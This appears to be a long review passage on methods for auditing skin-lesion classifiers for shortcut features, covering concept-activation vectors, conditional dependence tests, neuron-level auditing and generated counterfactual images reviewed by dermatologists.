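The ISIC archive now distributes MONET scores with its own data. ISIC describes MILK10k as 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions, one clinical and one dermoscopic per lesion. Every image has MONET scores for seven groups of concepts, including hair, gel and pen ink. ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, a public challenge, supplies the scores as input data. Competitors can use them to check whether a classifier's errors correlate with ink, but they can also feed the ink score into the classifier, which could then rely on ink without detecting it in the image. Ink may be a weaker clue here than in older collections, because doctors biopsied or removed 95.7% of the lesions, including benign ones.

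Other researchers use MONET to pick out test images. Chu, Oh and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating the Trustworthiness*, a workshop paper on networks that trace a lesion's outline, retrieved the 200 dermoscopic images with the highest score for each prompt. The mean score was 0.949 for "blue" but only 0.671 for "gel". Gel may be rare in that collection or hard for MONET to recognise, or the word may fit pictures of it poorly. In each case, the gel set probably has more images that lack the named feature than the blue set does, so a test on it would underestimate the effect of gel.

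The public model card, *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, presents the model as a research tool and rules out any deployed use. MONET has also become a standard point of comparison. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) compares it with four other image-text models and uses MONET's list of concepts for all but one of them. In the benchmark by Yuceyalcin and colleagues, MONET did well at distinguishing 40 lesion subtypes but less well on broader classes.

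*Towards Concept-based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses ChatGPT to generate five phrases describing each dermoscopic concept, and scores an image for the concept by averaging its similarity to the five phrases. It then weights the concept scores with numbers from an earlier melanoma model to reach a diagnosis. Longer descriptions may help with technical terms that CLIP has rarely seen, but they may be less useful for artifacts with plain names, such as rulers.

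DermLIP is a newer CLIP-style model whose training set, Derm1M, has about ten times as many image-text pairs as MONET's, but more pairs do not guarantee better scores. Marini, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, describe many Derm1M images as noisy, with lesions off-centre or in the background, and the texts as short on detail about the lesion. They used four models, including DermLIP, to generate notes for skin images without revealing the diagnosis, and trained a new image-text model on each set of notes. At retrieving the notes that matched an image, the model trained on DermLIP's notes beat the other three on 13 of 15 datasets. A model trained on simple notes filled in from the recorded diagnosis and other data beat all four on every dataset. On the dermoscopic images of MILK10k, it scored 0.638, against 0.435 for the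 model trained on DermLIP's notes. The experiment tested descriptions of lesions, so it does not show how well DermLIP recognises ink, gel and borders.

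## Concept vectors and other tests of what a network encodes

MONET's scores describe images, so they don't show whether a classifier encodes the same features. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's. An auditor with access to the network can examine these activations. A network can encode a feature without using it, as in the invented ruler example, so the auditor has to measure both encoding and use.

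### Finding a direction for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which makes both measurements. For rulers and melanoma, the procedure is:

1. Choose one layer. Collect images that show a ruler and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues found about 30 images of a concept enough in some of their experiments.
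2. Run the images through the network and record the layer's activations. If the layer has *m* numbers, each image becomes a point in a space of *m* dimensions.
3. Fit a linear separator, which is a flat boundary with the ruler images on one side and the random images on the other.
4. Take the boundary's normal, the arrow of length 1 that leaves it at a right angle on the ruler side. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
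5. For each melanoma image, calculate whether a tiny step along *v* would raise the network's melanoma score.

If the separator also works on new images, the layer encodes rulers. Step 5 is about use. Write *f*(*x*) for the activations of image *x*, and *h* for the rest of the network, which turns activations into the melanoma score. The sensitivity of image *x* to the concept is a directional derivative:

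*S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

The TCAV score is the share of melanoma images for which this is positive:

TCAV = (number of melanoma images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of melanoma images).

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, one that rises when a ruler is present and one that rises with lesion size. If rulers appear equally often beside large and small lesions, the ruler vector is (1, 0). If the gradient ∇*h* at one image is (0.3, 0.5), then *S* = 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, which is positive, so the image counts towards the TCAV score.

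The TCAV score does not measure the size of a concept's effect. It is 1 whether rulers barely raise the network's melanoma output for every melanoma image or double it. At the last layer before the output, the score can only be 0 or 1, because the rest of the network is a weighted sum and its gradient is the same for every image.

Even a meaningless set of images gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They typically refitted the vector 500 times, each time against new random images, and used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. They also halved the significance threshold to correct for testing more than one hypothesis. A small effect can pass this test. If the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would pass easily.

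### Dermatologists' criteria inside a classifier

In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), Lucieri, Malik and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts lesions into nevus, melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. The network, an Inception v4 trained on 9,640 images, was one component of a system that the RECOD laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil built for a 2017 challenge. The full system had the best AUROC for melanoma in the challenge, 0.874.

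They took their concepts from the criteria that dermatologists use with a dermatoscope, which experts had already labelled in two image collections. They used the 823 images of melanomas and nevi from Derm7pt and all 200 images from PH2. They fitted 20 vectors per concept in a middle layer and compared the TCAV scores with those of 50 vectors fitted to randomly labelled images. The table gives the Derm7pt results.

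| Criterion | Appearance | Images | Raised the score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | Even grid of pigmented lines | 335 | Nevus |
| Atypical pigment network | Uneven grid | 216 | Melanoma |
| Regular streaks | Lines radiating evenly from the lesion | 96 | Nevus |
| Irregular streaks | Lines unevenly spread along the edge | 237 | Melanoma |
| Regular dots and globules | Small round spots, evenly placed | 300 | Nevus |
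| Irregular dots and globules | Spots of uneven size or position | 390 | Melanoma |
| Regression structures | Grey-blue dots or scar-white areas | 233 | Melanoma |
| Blue-whitish veil | Blue patch under a whitish haze | 182 | Melanoma |

Every direction agrees with the dermatology literature. Lucieri and colleagues plotted the scores without giving their values, so only the directions can be compared. The PH2 results also agreed, but many of their separators did little better than chance, probably because PH2 has so few examples. For instance, only 25 images have regression structures. The team left out concepts whose separators were less than 55% accurate.

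The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the images that defined the concepts showed melanomas or nevi. A blue-whitish veil is much more common in melanomas, so a vector that separates images with a veil from images without one may partly point from "nevus" to "melanoma". Any competent classifier's melanoma score rises in that direction, whether or not it responds to veils. This could also explain why the criteria that raised the melanoma score mostly raised the keratosis score too, since the vectors may mean little more than "not a nevus". Lucieri and colleagues instead explain the keratosis results by citing reports that keratoses can show dots and network-like structures. Fitting the vectors on melanomas alone, with and without a veil, would help decide between the two explanations.

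The study also tested no artifacts. A network can respond to veils and streaks and still rely on rulers.

### When one direction stands for several things

TCAV assumes that a vector fitted to ruler images represents only rulers. If doctors in the two-number example mostly measure large lesions, the separator can use lesion size as well as the ruler, and the vector might become (0.8, 0.6). A network that gives rulers no weight, with gradient (0, 0.5), then has a sensitivity of 0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as before. The sensitivity is positive for every melanoma, so the ruler score is 1.

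Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced this failure with simple drawings. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, among other shapes, on drawings in which only triangles could be red. TCAV gave high scores to stripes, triangles and red. But the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably did not need the colour. Skin images also have many features that tend to occur together. A 2026 test with planted artifacts, covered in a later section, found that concept vectors can flag artifacts a network never learned.

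Nicolson and colleagues then tried the method on melanoma. They trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019 (validation AUROC 0.91) and took concepts from Derm7pt, with 70 images per concept, labelling rulers, dark corners and dark borders themselves. The separators were 80–90% accurate for the artifacts but only 50–65% accurate for the dermatologists' criteria. For those criteria, the team replaced the random comparison images with images in which experts had marked the criterion as absent. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite criteria, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, became unusually similar. They suspect this happened because the two vectors share the same comparison images, and they concluded that neither set of vectors for the medical criteria gives meaningful scores.

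The results for artifacts were also inconclusive. There was weak evidence that the network used dark corners. For rulers, the TCAV score was above the level of random vectors in one layer and below it in a later layer, although the separators in the two layers were almost equally accurate. An auditor who tested only one of these layers would have concluded that rulers push the network either towards melanoma or away from it, depending on the layer.

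Such conflicts between layers follow from how the method works. Nicolson and colleagues proved that a vector in an early layer and one in a later layer have the same effect only if the layers between them combine a linear function with one that repeats at exact multiples of the early vector. They noted that real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest for 14% of the concept and class pairs they checked. They recommend fitting vectors in several layers.

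A concept's position in the example images also affects its vector. In one study, the vectors for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the separators used to find the vectors more accurate and produced significant scores in more layers, so the borders in the original examples had been unevenly placed.

A concept may also not lie along a single direction. If rulers at the top of a picture move the activations one way and rulers at the bottom move them the opposite way, the images without rulers lie in the middle, and no flat boundary separates them from the images with rulers. A network may therefore encode a concept even when the separator is inaccurate.

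### Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues used a statistical method to address one kind of co-occurrence. The method requires only a classifier's outputs, the correct diagnoses and a measurement of the feature in each image.

The earlier invented collection, with rulers beside 80 of 200 melanomas and 80 of 800 nevi, shows why the diagnosis matters. Suppose a network ignores rulers and gives every melanoma 0.9 and every nevus 0.1. Its average score is 0.50 on images with rulers and 0.21 on images without them, simply because more of the ruler images show melanomas. Among melanomas alone, or nevi alone, the ruler makes no difference. Reimers and colleagues therefore tested whether feature *X* and prediction *Ŷ* still depend on each other once the diagnosis *Y* is fixed. They used three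 tests:

- Partial correlation subtracts from each feature value and each prediction the average for that diagnosis, then correlates what remains. It detects only straight-line relations.
- The fast conditional independence test checks whether a decision tree can use one variable to predict the other.
- The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion detects curved relations as well, by comparing how similar images are in feature and in prediction.

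A feature counted as used if at least two tests showed a dependence at the 1% level. The tests covered 23 classifier outputs: nine for melanoma, six for seborrheic keratosis, and eight from an ensemble that follows the winning method of the ISIC 2019 challenge, with one output per diagnosis. The 23 outputs are not independent evidence. The melanoma and seborrheic keratosis outputs differ partly in how they combine predictions from altered copies of an image, so those 15 may come from only six trained networks.

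The features included the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to score a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures. The table shows how many outputs used each feature.

| Feature | Melanoma (9) | Keratosis (6) | Ensemble (8) | All (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Colour of the lesion | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
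| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

Reimers and colleagues concluded that the classifiers use asymmetry, border and dermoscopic structures but not colour. The claims about asymmetry and border hold for the melanoma networks, but the claimed difference between structures and colour is doubtful. They write that six outputs used structures, but their detailed results show only four, which is fewer than the number that used colour. Their colour measure was also crude, because it counted how many of six colours appeared in at least one pixel of the lesion, so a few stray pixels could change the count.

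The bias results are more worrying, because nearly all the outputs depended on coloured patches and on age. A network might estimate age from clues such as body hair. Skin colour was measured from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of each image, so the measurement may partly reflect the lighting or the camera.

A feature that the study counts as "used" may only be correlated with what a network relies on. As a check, the team also tested four features that should be useless, such as the lesion's angle in the picture. In the detailed results, 3 of the 92 combinations came out as used. In two of these, the ensemble's melanoma and nevus outputs appeared to depend on the image's position in the ISIC archive. No network can see that position, but images from one source have consecutive numbers, so the outputs probably depended on something that differs between sources.

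The same problem affects the other features. Comparing only lesions with the same diagnosis removes correlations that arise from the diagnosis, but not those with other causes. Patches mark the moles of schoolchildren, so a network that reacted only to children's skin would also score benign lesions with patches differently from other benign lesions. Inserting a patch into an image, as *S²COPE* did, avoids this ambiguity.

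### Ranking thousands of concepts

TCAV needs example images for every concept. Janizek and colleagues removed this step in visual concept ranking, the method that outperformed a CLIP-only audit on simple drawings. They applied it to OpenFlamingo, an open family of large multimodal models. The ranking has four steps:

1. Score every image against every concept with CLIP. The concepts were the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatology terms.
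2. For each concept, fit a linear regression that predicts these scores from the model's activations. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector *vₖ*.
3. Calculate the concept's average effect on the model's log-probability *S* of answering "malignant": ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(*aᵢ*) · *vₖ*, where *aᵢ* are the activations for image *i*. Unlike the TCAV score, this average keeps the size of the effect.
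4. Repeat on random resamples of the images, and keep the concepts whose average differs from zero at a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of concepts.

With 20,000 concepts, the threshold is 0.0000025. The whole ranking took about 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card. In the drawings, the results tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features, but not for the two pairs about position (top against bottom and left against right). The method may therefore be poorly suited to dark corners and borders.

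Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain an odd pattern in commercial models. When a prompt included example lesions with their diagnoses, ChatGPT became better at classifying lesions on dark skin but worse on light skin. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern on DDI images, and its internals could be inspected. The concept ranking linked "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" with malignancy in every setting except light skin with examples in the prompt. The images that best matched either concept showed blue or purple ink.

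To test this, the team used the image generator Gemini 3 to make close-ups of bare skin of Fitzpatrick types I–II and V–VI, and drew four purple dots at random places on each. The results matched the ranking. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on dark skin with or without examples in the prompt, but on light skin only without examples. Dark purple stands out less on dark skin, so poor visibility does not explain the difference. The team suggests that the examples may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin types. The results of an ink test on such a model therefore apply only to the prompt and skin types that the auditor tried.

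Like the Heidelberg photographs, these pairs isolate the effect of ink, but the images contain no lesion. The dots are the only marks on the skin, so the model may have treated them as lesions. The experiment does not show how much ink would change the model's output for a real mole.

Janizek and colleagues found that concepts such as "neck", "collar" and "teeth" lowered the larger OpenFlamingo-4B's predicted probability of malignancy. So did "hair", whose best matches were pictures of scalps. They also placed patches of synthetic light skin on faces and scalps, and the model rated them as less likely to be malignant than skin on a neutral background. They describe this as a lower rating for identical lesions, but the patches contained no lesions. They did not run the background tests on dark skin.

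### Checking a network neuron by neuron

Even a long list of concepts may omit the one a network uses. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts from the network's neurons instead. For each neuron (one of the numbers in a layer), SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. An image-text model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of those lists represents the neuron.

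With SemanticLens, an auditor writes one list of phrases for valid concepts and another for spurious ones. A neuron's alignment with each list is its highest similarity to any phrase on the list, minus its similarity to an empty prompt. SemanticLens also estimates how much each neuron contributes to a diagnosis. A neuron that matches a spurious phrase and contributes strongly is a warning sign. If a neuron matches neither list, a person needs to look at its images.

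Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, that separates melanoma from other lesions in ISIC data. They took their valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, a guide to the visual signs of melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. A single photograph can't show evolution, and it shows diameter only if the image has a scale. The audit also found neurons for red skin and blue plasters, which the network used as evidence for "other", and for scale bars, which it used slightly more for melanoma. The plaster and scale bar results agree with the hand counts of patches and rulers.

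Images that contain an artifact but not the object show how far the artifact alone can change a network's answer, which a neuron's contribution does not show. Dreyer and colleagues ran this test on a network for everyday photographs, in which neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to the answer "ox". They generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. When a picture contained one of the three, the network's "ox" score still distinguished it from real photographs of oxen almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. With all three together, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. A skin lesion classifier might likewise be misled by a ruler, ink and a dark border in one image but not by a ruler alone.

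The method works best when each neuron responds to one thing. Dreyer and colleagues found several neurons that respond to more than one thing in a VGG-16 trained on everyday photographs, and no single phrase matches such neurons well. The melanoma classifier is also a VGG-16, so some of its shortcuts could be encoded in neurons that match neither list.

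## Generated counterfactual images reviewed by dermatologists

A concept test covers only the concepts on its list. To find others, an auditor can have a program alter an image until the classifier changes its answer, then ask doctors what is different. The altered version is called a counterfactual image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five skin lesion classifiers this way in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They also described the audit in a preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and in a chapter of DeGrave's 2024 thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*.

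### Five classifiers, two of them from phone apps

| Classifier | Origin | Network | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier of 2017 | Inception-V3 | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has European approval | ResNet-152 | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Compact network similar to MnasNet | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | MobileNetV1 | Unknown |
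| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of the 2020 ISIC challenge | Three EfficientNets | Dermoscopic |

The method needs the classifier's weights, and the developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share theirs. The phone apps were easier to audit because each download contained the network. The team unpacked the Android files, rebuilt both networks and compared the copies with the originals on 1,000 images. The SSCD copy gave identical outputs, and the Scanoma copy's outputs correlated at 0.99 with the original's. Outsiders can therefore sometimes run this kind of audit even when the maker has not published the weights.

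The SIIM-ISIC classifier is a stand-in for the challenge winner, which combined 90 networks and was too slow to audit. The stand-in reached an AUROC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with 0.985 for the winner.

DeGrave and colleagues tested how well each classifier separated melanomas from look-alikes: benign moles, seborrheic keratoses and dermatofibromas, which are harmless firm bumps. They used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019, 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k and 282 clinical images from DDI, a collection that researchers also use to test for gaps between skin tones. They plotted the AUROCs as bars without printing the values, but the text describes the pattern:

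- On ISIC, ModelDerm did worst. It had never trained on dermoscopic images, while some of the other classifiers had probably trained on these very ones.
- On the clinical images, SIIM-ISIC did best, although it had trained on none.
- On DDI, the only collection known to be new to all five classifiers, none did satisfactorily.

At least one result was worse than guessing. The thesis gives a more favourable interpretation of the overall pattern than the preprint does. Most of the classifiers worked to some extent on unfamiliar images, so they probably relied partly on real signs of disease.

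### How the generator alters an image

The team adapted Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, a method that Singla and colleagues published in 2020. It trains a generator, a network that takes a real image and a target score and produces an altered image. The target is one of ten evenly spaced scores from 0.05 to 0.95. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered images from real ones, while the classifier under audit stays unchanged.

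Training adjusts the generator to lower a penalty with three terms:

*L* = *L*(realism) + *L*(score) + 3 × *L*(reconstruction).

The realism term is high when the discriminator can tell that an image is generated. The score term measures how far the classifier's output for the altered image is from the target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. For the reconstruction term, the generator receives its own altered image, with the original score range as the target. The term measures how far the result is from the original image. This discourages the generator from replacing the lesion with a different one, because it could not then recover the original.

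In one example, Scanoma gave a lesion a score of 0.82, above its threshold of 0.50. The generator produced a "benign" version that scored 0.08 and a "malignant" version that scored 0.94. The benign version had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. If the generator changes only features that affect Scanoma's score, both differences must affect it.

The team compared the two generated versions with each other rather than with the original photograph. A generator can leave traces, such as slight changes in texture, on every image it makes. Both versions should share these traces, so a reviewer is less likely to mistake them for something the classifier uses.

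The reconstruction weight of 3 affects how much the images change. The team chose it by eye, lowering it step by step from the original method's 100 until they could see differences between the two versions. The number of differences that reviewers later found therefore depends partly on this choice.

### Stopping changes that the classifier ignores

In the original method, the discriminator also receives the target score, and it compares each altered image with real images that the classifier scored similarly. This can produce false evidence of a shortcut. Suppose a classifier does not use rulers, but many of the melanomas it scores highly were photographed beside one. Adding a ruler then makes a generated high-score image look more like the real ones. An auditor who saw rulers appear in the "malignant" versions would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them.

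DeGrave and colleagues removed the score from the discriminator, which now compares altered images with real images of every kind, so a ruler no longer makes a high-score image more convincing than a low-score one. To test the change, they trained a classifier on ordinary ISIC images, then trained generators on images in which they had added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image. The classifier's training images did not contain the dot, so the classifier was unlikely to depend on it. The generator trained with the original discriminator altered the dot, but the one trained with the new discriminator did not.

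This is good evidence that the change removes one cause of false findings, but the test used only one artifact and one classifier. It does not show that the generator can always alter one real feature without altering a similar one.

The team also replaced the generator's architecture because the original could not reproduce fine details such as hairs, which would have made reliance on hair hard to detect.

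They trained two generators for each of the five classifiers, one on ISIC and one on Fitzpatrick17k. DDI was too small to train on. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. When they retrained the Scanoma generator from scratch, its images changed the same key attributes as before.

### What the dermatologists did

The team first screened the generated images, requiring the two versions of each lesion to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists also checked the images for visible flaws, such as marks resembling water droplets, and either could reject an image. The team kept a lesion only if its images passed for all five classifiers, which let them compare the classifiers on the same lesions. This left 92 of the 889 lesions from Fitzpatrick17k, and the team used 100 from ISIC to have a similar number.

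The 192 lesions and five classifiers gave 960 image pairs. Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years' experience, reviewed the pairs independently. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. A program shuffled the lesions and classifiers and randomly placed the "malignant" version on the left or right. This blinding was important because the dermatologists were members of the research team.

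For each pair, the reviewers judged which image was more likely to show a melanoma and identified the attributes that differed. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a menu, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one entry. The reviewers used the menu for the remaining pairs but could still type in new descriptions.

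Each attribute's score is the share of reviews that recorded it in a given direction:

score = (reviews recording the attribute as stronger in that version) / (number of images × number of reviewers).

An attribute counts as "malignant" if its score in the malignant direction is more than twice its score in the benign direction, and as "benign" if the reverse is true. For example, two reviewers who each assess 100 lesions produce 200 reviews. If they note more hair in the malignant version in 60 reviews and more in the benign version in 20, the scores are 0.30 and 0.10, so hair counts as malignant. If the counts were 60 and 35, the team would report no main direction.

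Cohen's kappa measured agreement between each reviewer and each classifier on which image looked more malignant. Since the position was random, a reviewer would agree with the classifier on about half the pairs by chance, so agreement on 90% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.8. A negative kappa means the reviewer chose the version the classifier scored as benign in more than half the pairs.

### What changed in the images

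Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier on both kinds of image. The reviewers noted it in most pairs, and the malignant version was nearly always the darker one, which agrees with how dermatologists read lesions. For DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, the malignant versions of dermoscopic images also tended to have an atypical pigment network. Malignant versions usually had more colours too, and a blue-white veil was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC.

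ModelDerm was the exception, because on dermoscopic images darker pigment made its prediction more benign and its kappa with the dermatologists was negative. It misclassified one melanoma as benign, and the generated version that it called malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair. Scanoma had the highest kappa on both collections, but other classifiers were more accurate, so closer agreement with dermatologists about what looks malignant did not always mean higher accuracy.

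Many of the differences were outside the lesion. The preprint's supplement lists the ten most frequent attributes for each classifier on each kind of image. The table shows which classifiers' lists included each background feature.

| Background feature | Dermoscopic images | Clinical images | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker colour | All five | ModelDerm, SSCD | Depends on the classifier |
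| Brown spots | DeepDerm, Scanoma, SSCD | DeepDerm, Scanoma, SSCD | Depends on the classifier |
| Hair | ModelDerm, SIIM-ISIC | DeepDerm, SSCD | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| Skin grooves | ModelDerm, Scanoma | None | Benign |
| Redness | DeepDerm, SIIM-ISIC | All five | Depends on the classifier and the kind of image |
| Darker skin | SIIM-ISIC | All five | Malignant in clinical images |

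Some of these features may carry medical information. Brown spots can reflect sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. Hair and skin grooves give clues to where on the body the lesion is, and grooves also give clues to the patient's age. Redness around a lesion occurs with melanoma but also with irritated keratoses. However, no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses brown spots, and the team found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use these background features. They judged that reliance on lighting or colour balance was almost certainly undesirable.

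A feature with some medical meaning can still cause errors. Scanoma misclassified one benign lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. In another false alarm, Scanoma responded to dark pigment and an atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied that lesion too.

Darker background skin was the second most common difference in clinical images. In some images, the generator darkened only an area already in shadow or the edge of the lesion, which made the lesion look larger. In others, it darkened all the skin. The team could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, dim lighting or camera settings, because the generator may not separate them. The difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. A later section covers direct tests of skin tone.

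### Why ink, rulers and borders did not appear

None of the ten lists in the supplement includes ink, rulers or dermoscopic borders. ("Scale" appears in some, but it means flaking skin.) The supplement prints only the top ten entries in each list, so these features may have appeared lower down. At most, the audit shows that they were not among the most frequent differences in the reviewed images.

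This is weak evidence that the classifiers ignore these artifacts. If artifacts were as common in the 100 reviewed dermoscopic images as in Wegley and colleagues' counts for ISIC 2019, two or three images had ink, about 14 had a ruler and about 36 had a dark border. With so few inked images, ink had almost no chance of ranking high unless the generator added it to clean images. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the audit gives limited information about rare features, such as patches.

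Dark borders are too common for rarity to explain their absence. The team cropped each image to its central square before the classifier saw it, which removes part of many borders. The reconstruction term may also discourage the generator from changing rulers and borders, though this is untested. A generator that erased a ruler would have to redraw it in the same place to recover the original, whereas it can easily add and remove a pink tint. If both changes moved the score equally, training would probably favour the tint.

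The reviewers were free to describe anything they noticed, but they could only notice features that the generator changed, so a classifier could pass this audit and still fail the Heidelberg ink test.

### The colour test

To check the findings, DeGrave and colleagues wanted to change one attribute at a time and measure the classifiers' responses. They could do this reliably for colour. They converted all 20,260 ISIC images to CIELUV, a colour system that separates lightness (*L\**) from two colour coordinates (*u\** and *v\**). They shifted only the colour coordinates, by 20 units in various directions, and converted the images back. They then compared each classifier's scores before and after.

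The results matched the dermatologists' findings in direction. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest average change in any classifier's score was a drop of 0.17, for DeepDerm.

Like the test with overlaid scale bars, this test shows reliance in the strict sense, and it does so on many more images than the dermatologists reviewed. But the colour shift affected the lesion as well as the skin, so the test confirms reliance on overall colour balance, not on pink skin in particular. A different lamp or camera setting could produce a similar change.

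The opposite responses may come from different training images, since redness can be associated with malignancy at one hospital and with benign lesions at another, as in Barcelona and Vienna. Nobody outside the company can check this for Scanoma because its training images are unknown.

The team did not run this test on hair, brown spots, skin grooves or darker background skin. They explained that existing techniques could not reliably change most of the attributes without changing others. That is a reasonable explanation for an atypical pigment network, but less so for darkness. CIELUV has a separate lightness coordinate, so the team could have darkened every image in the same way. This would have measured how much darkness alone changes the scores, though it would not have separated skin tone from dim lighting.

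### What the counts can and cannot measure

How often dermatologists noted an attribute does not measure how much it affects a classifier's score. SIIM-ISIC had the highest share of pairs that differed in pinkness, 42%, but DeepDerm's score changed most in the colour test. An attribute's frequency also depends on how many images could show it, how readily the generator changes it and how easily a dermatologist notices it, so a faint change that moves the score a lot may go unrecorded.

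The reviewers could also record only differences they could see and describe, so they would miss any pixel pattern that a network might use but that means nothing to a doctor. DeGrave and colleagues accepted this limit because they wanted results in medical terms. Lang, Traynis and Liu, two of whom worked at Google, also emphasised the physicians' contribution in *Explaining counterfactual images* (2023), a commentary on the audit.

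The screening may also have affected the results, because only about a tenth of the Fitzpatrick17k lesions passed it for all five classifiers. The generators may have handled plain images better than cluttered ones, which would have left images without ink, clothing or rulers overrepresented in the review.

The thesis describes the findings more cautiously than the preprint. The preprint says that three classifiers "base their decisions in part on" atypical pigment networks, while DeGrave says in the thesis only that the counterfactual images from those classifiers displayed such networks. The thesis's wording is safer for every attribute except colour balance, which the team tested separately.

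*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects to generators more broadly because their images may reflect what the generator learned about how images usually look, or flaws in the search for a solution, rather than the classifier's decision boundary. The paper proposes building counterfactuals without a generator. It argues that the most useful image for an audit is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it isn't the most realistic. That would remove the generator's bias, but dermatologists might find less realistic images harder to describe.

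### Clues to a patient's sex

Follow-up work in 2024 used counterfactual images and other methods to study how networks predict characteristics such as sex. Doctors can rarely tell a patient's sex from a dermoscopic image, but networks trained on 45,924 of these images predicted it with an AUROC of 0.78 on 23,461 images from other hospitals.

For this work, the researchers trained the generator on ISIC 2019 images without involving the classifier. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image of a lesion. They adjusted the numbers until the classifier's probability of "female" rose above 0.95, then started again from the same numbers and adjusted them until it fell below 0.05. About 60% of the starting points failed to give a usable pair within ten steps. Because the generator never learned from the classifier, it cannot have learned to add a feature just to change the score.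 It can still change several features at once if they occur together in the ISIC images.

The researchers also grouped similar-looking images and compared the groups that the network most often classified as male and as female. Hair was much more common in the male group. After they balanced hair between the sexes in the training images, they found that stickers were a possible clue to sex.

To estimate how much such clues explain, they reweighted the test images so that a clue no longer went with sex, then measured the fall in AUROC:

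share explained = (AUROC before − AUROC after) / (AUROC before − 0.5).

The identified clues explained about 44% of the network's performance, corresponding to a fall from 0.78 to roughly 0.66. This does not prove that the network used those clues, because reweighting also weakens the link between sex and anything that tends to appear with them.

A network that can infer sex could use it as a shortcut for predicting melanoma. Across the sources in the ISIC archive, the odds ratio between female sex and melanoma ranges from 0.475 to 1.185, so the association reverses between hospitals. When the researchers set this ratio to 0.5 in training and 2 in testing, the AUROC for melanoma on images from other hospitals was 6% lower than with no association. Hair may therefore influence a diagnosis partly because it indicates the patient's sex. The five-classifier audit could not distinguish this from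 a direct effect of hair.

### Diffusion models and classifiers with known answers

Newer work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Varshney and colleagues used one to make counterfactual images for an ISIC classifier and derived concepts from them. Rahman and colleagues' own audit works in the opposite direction from Progressive Exaggeration, because they change a chosen feature and measure the classifier's response, so the generator never learns from the classifier.

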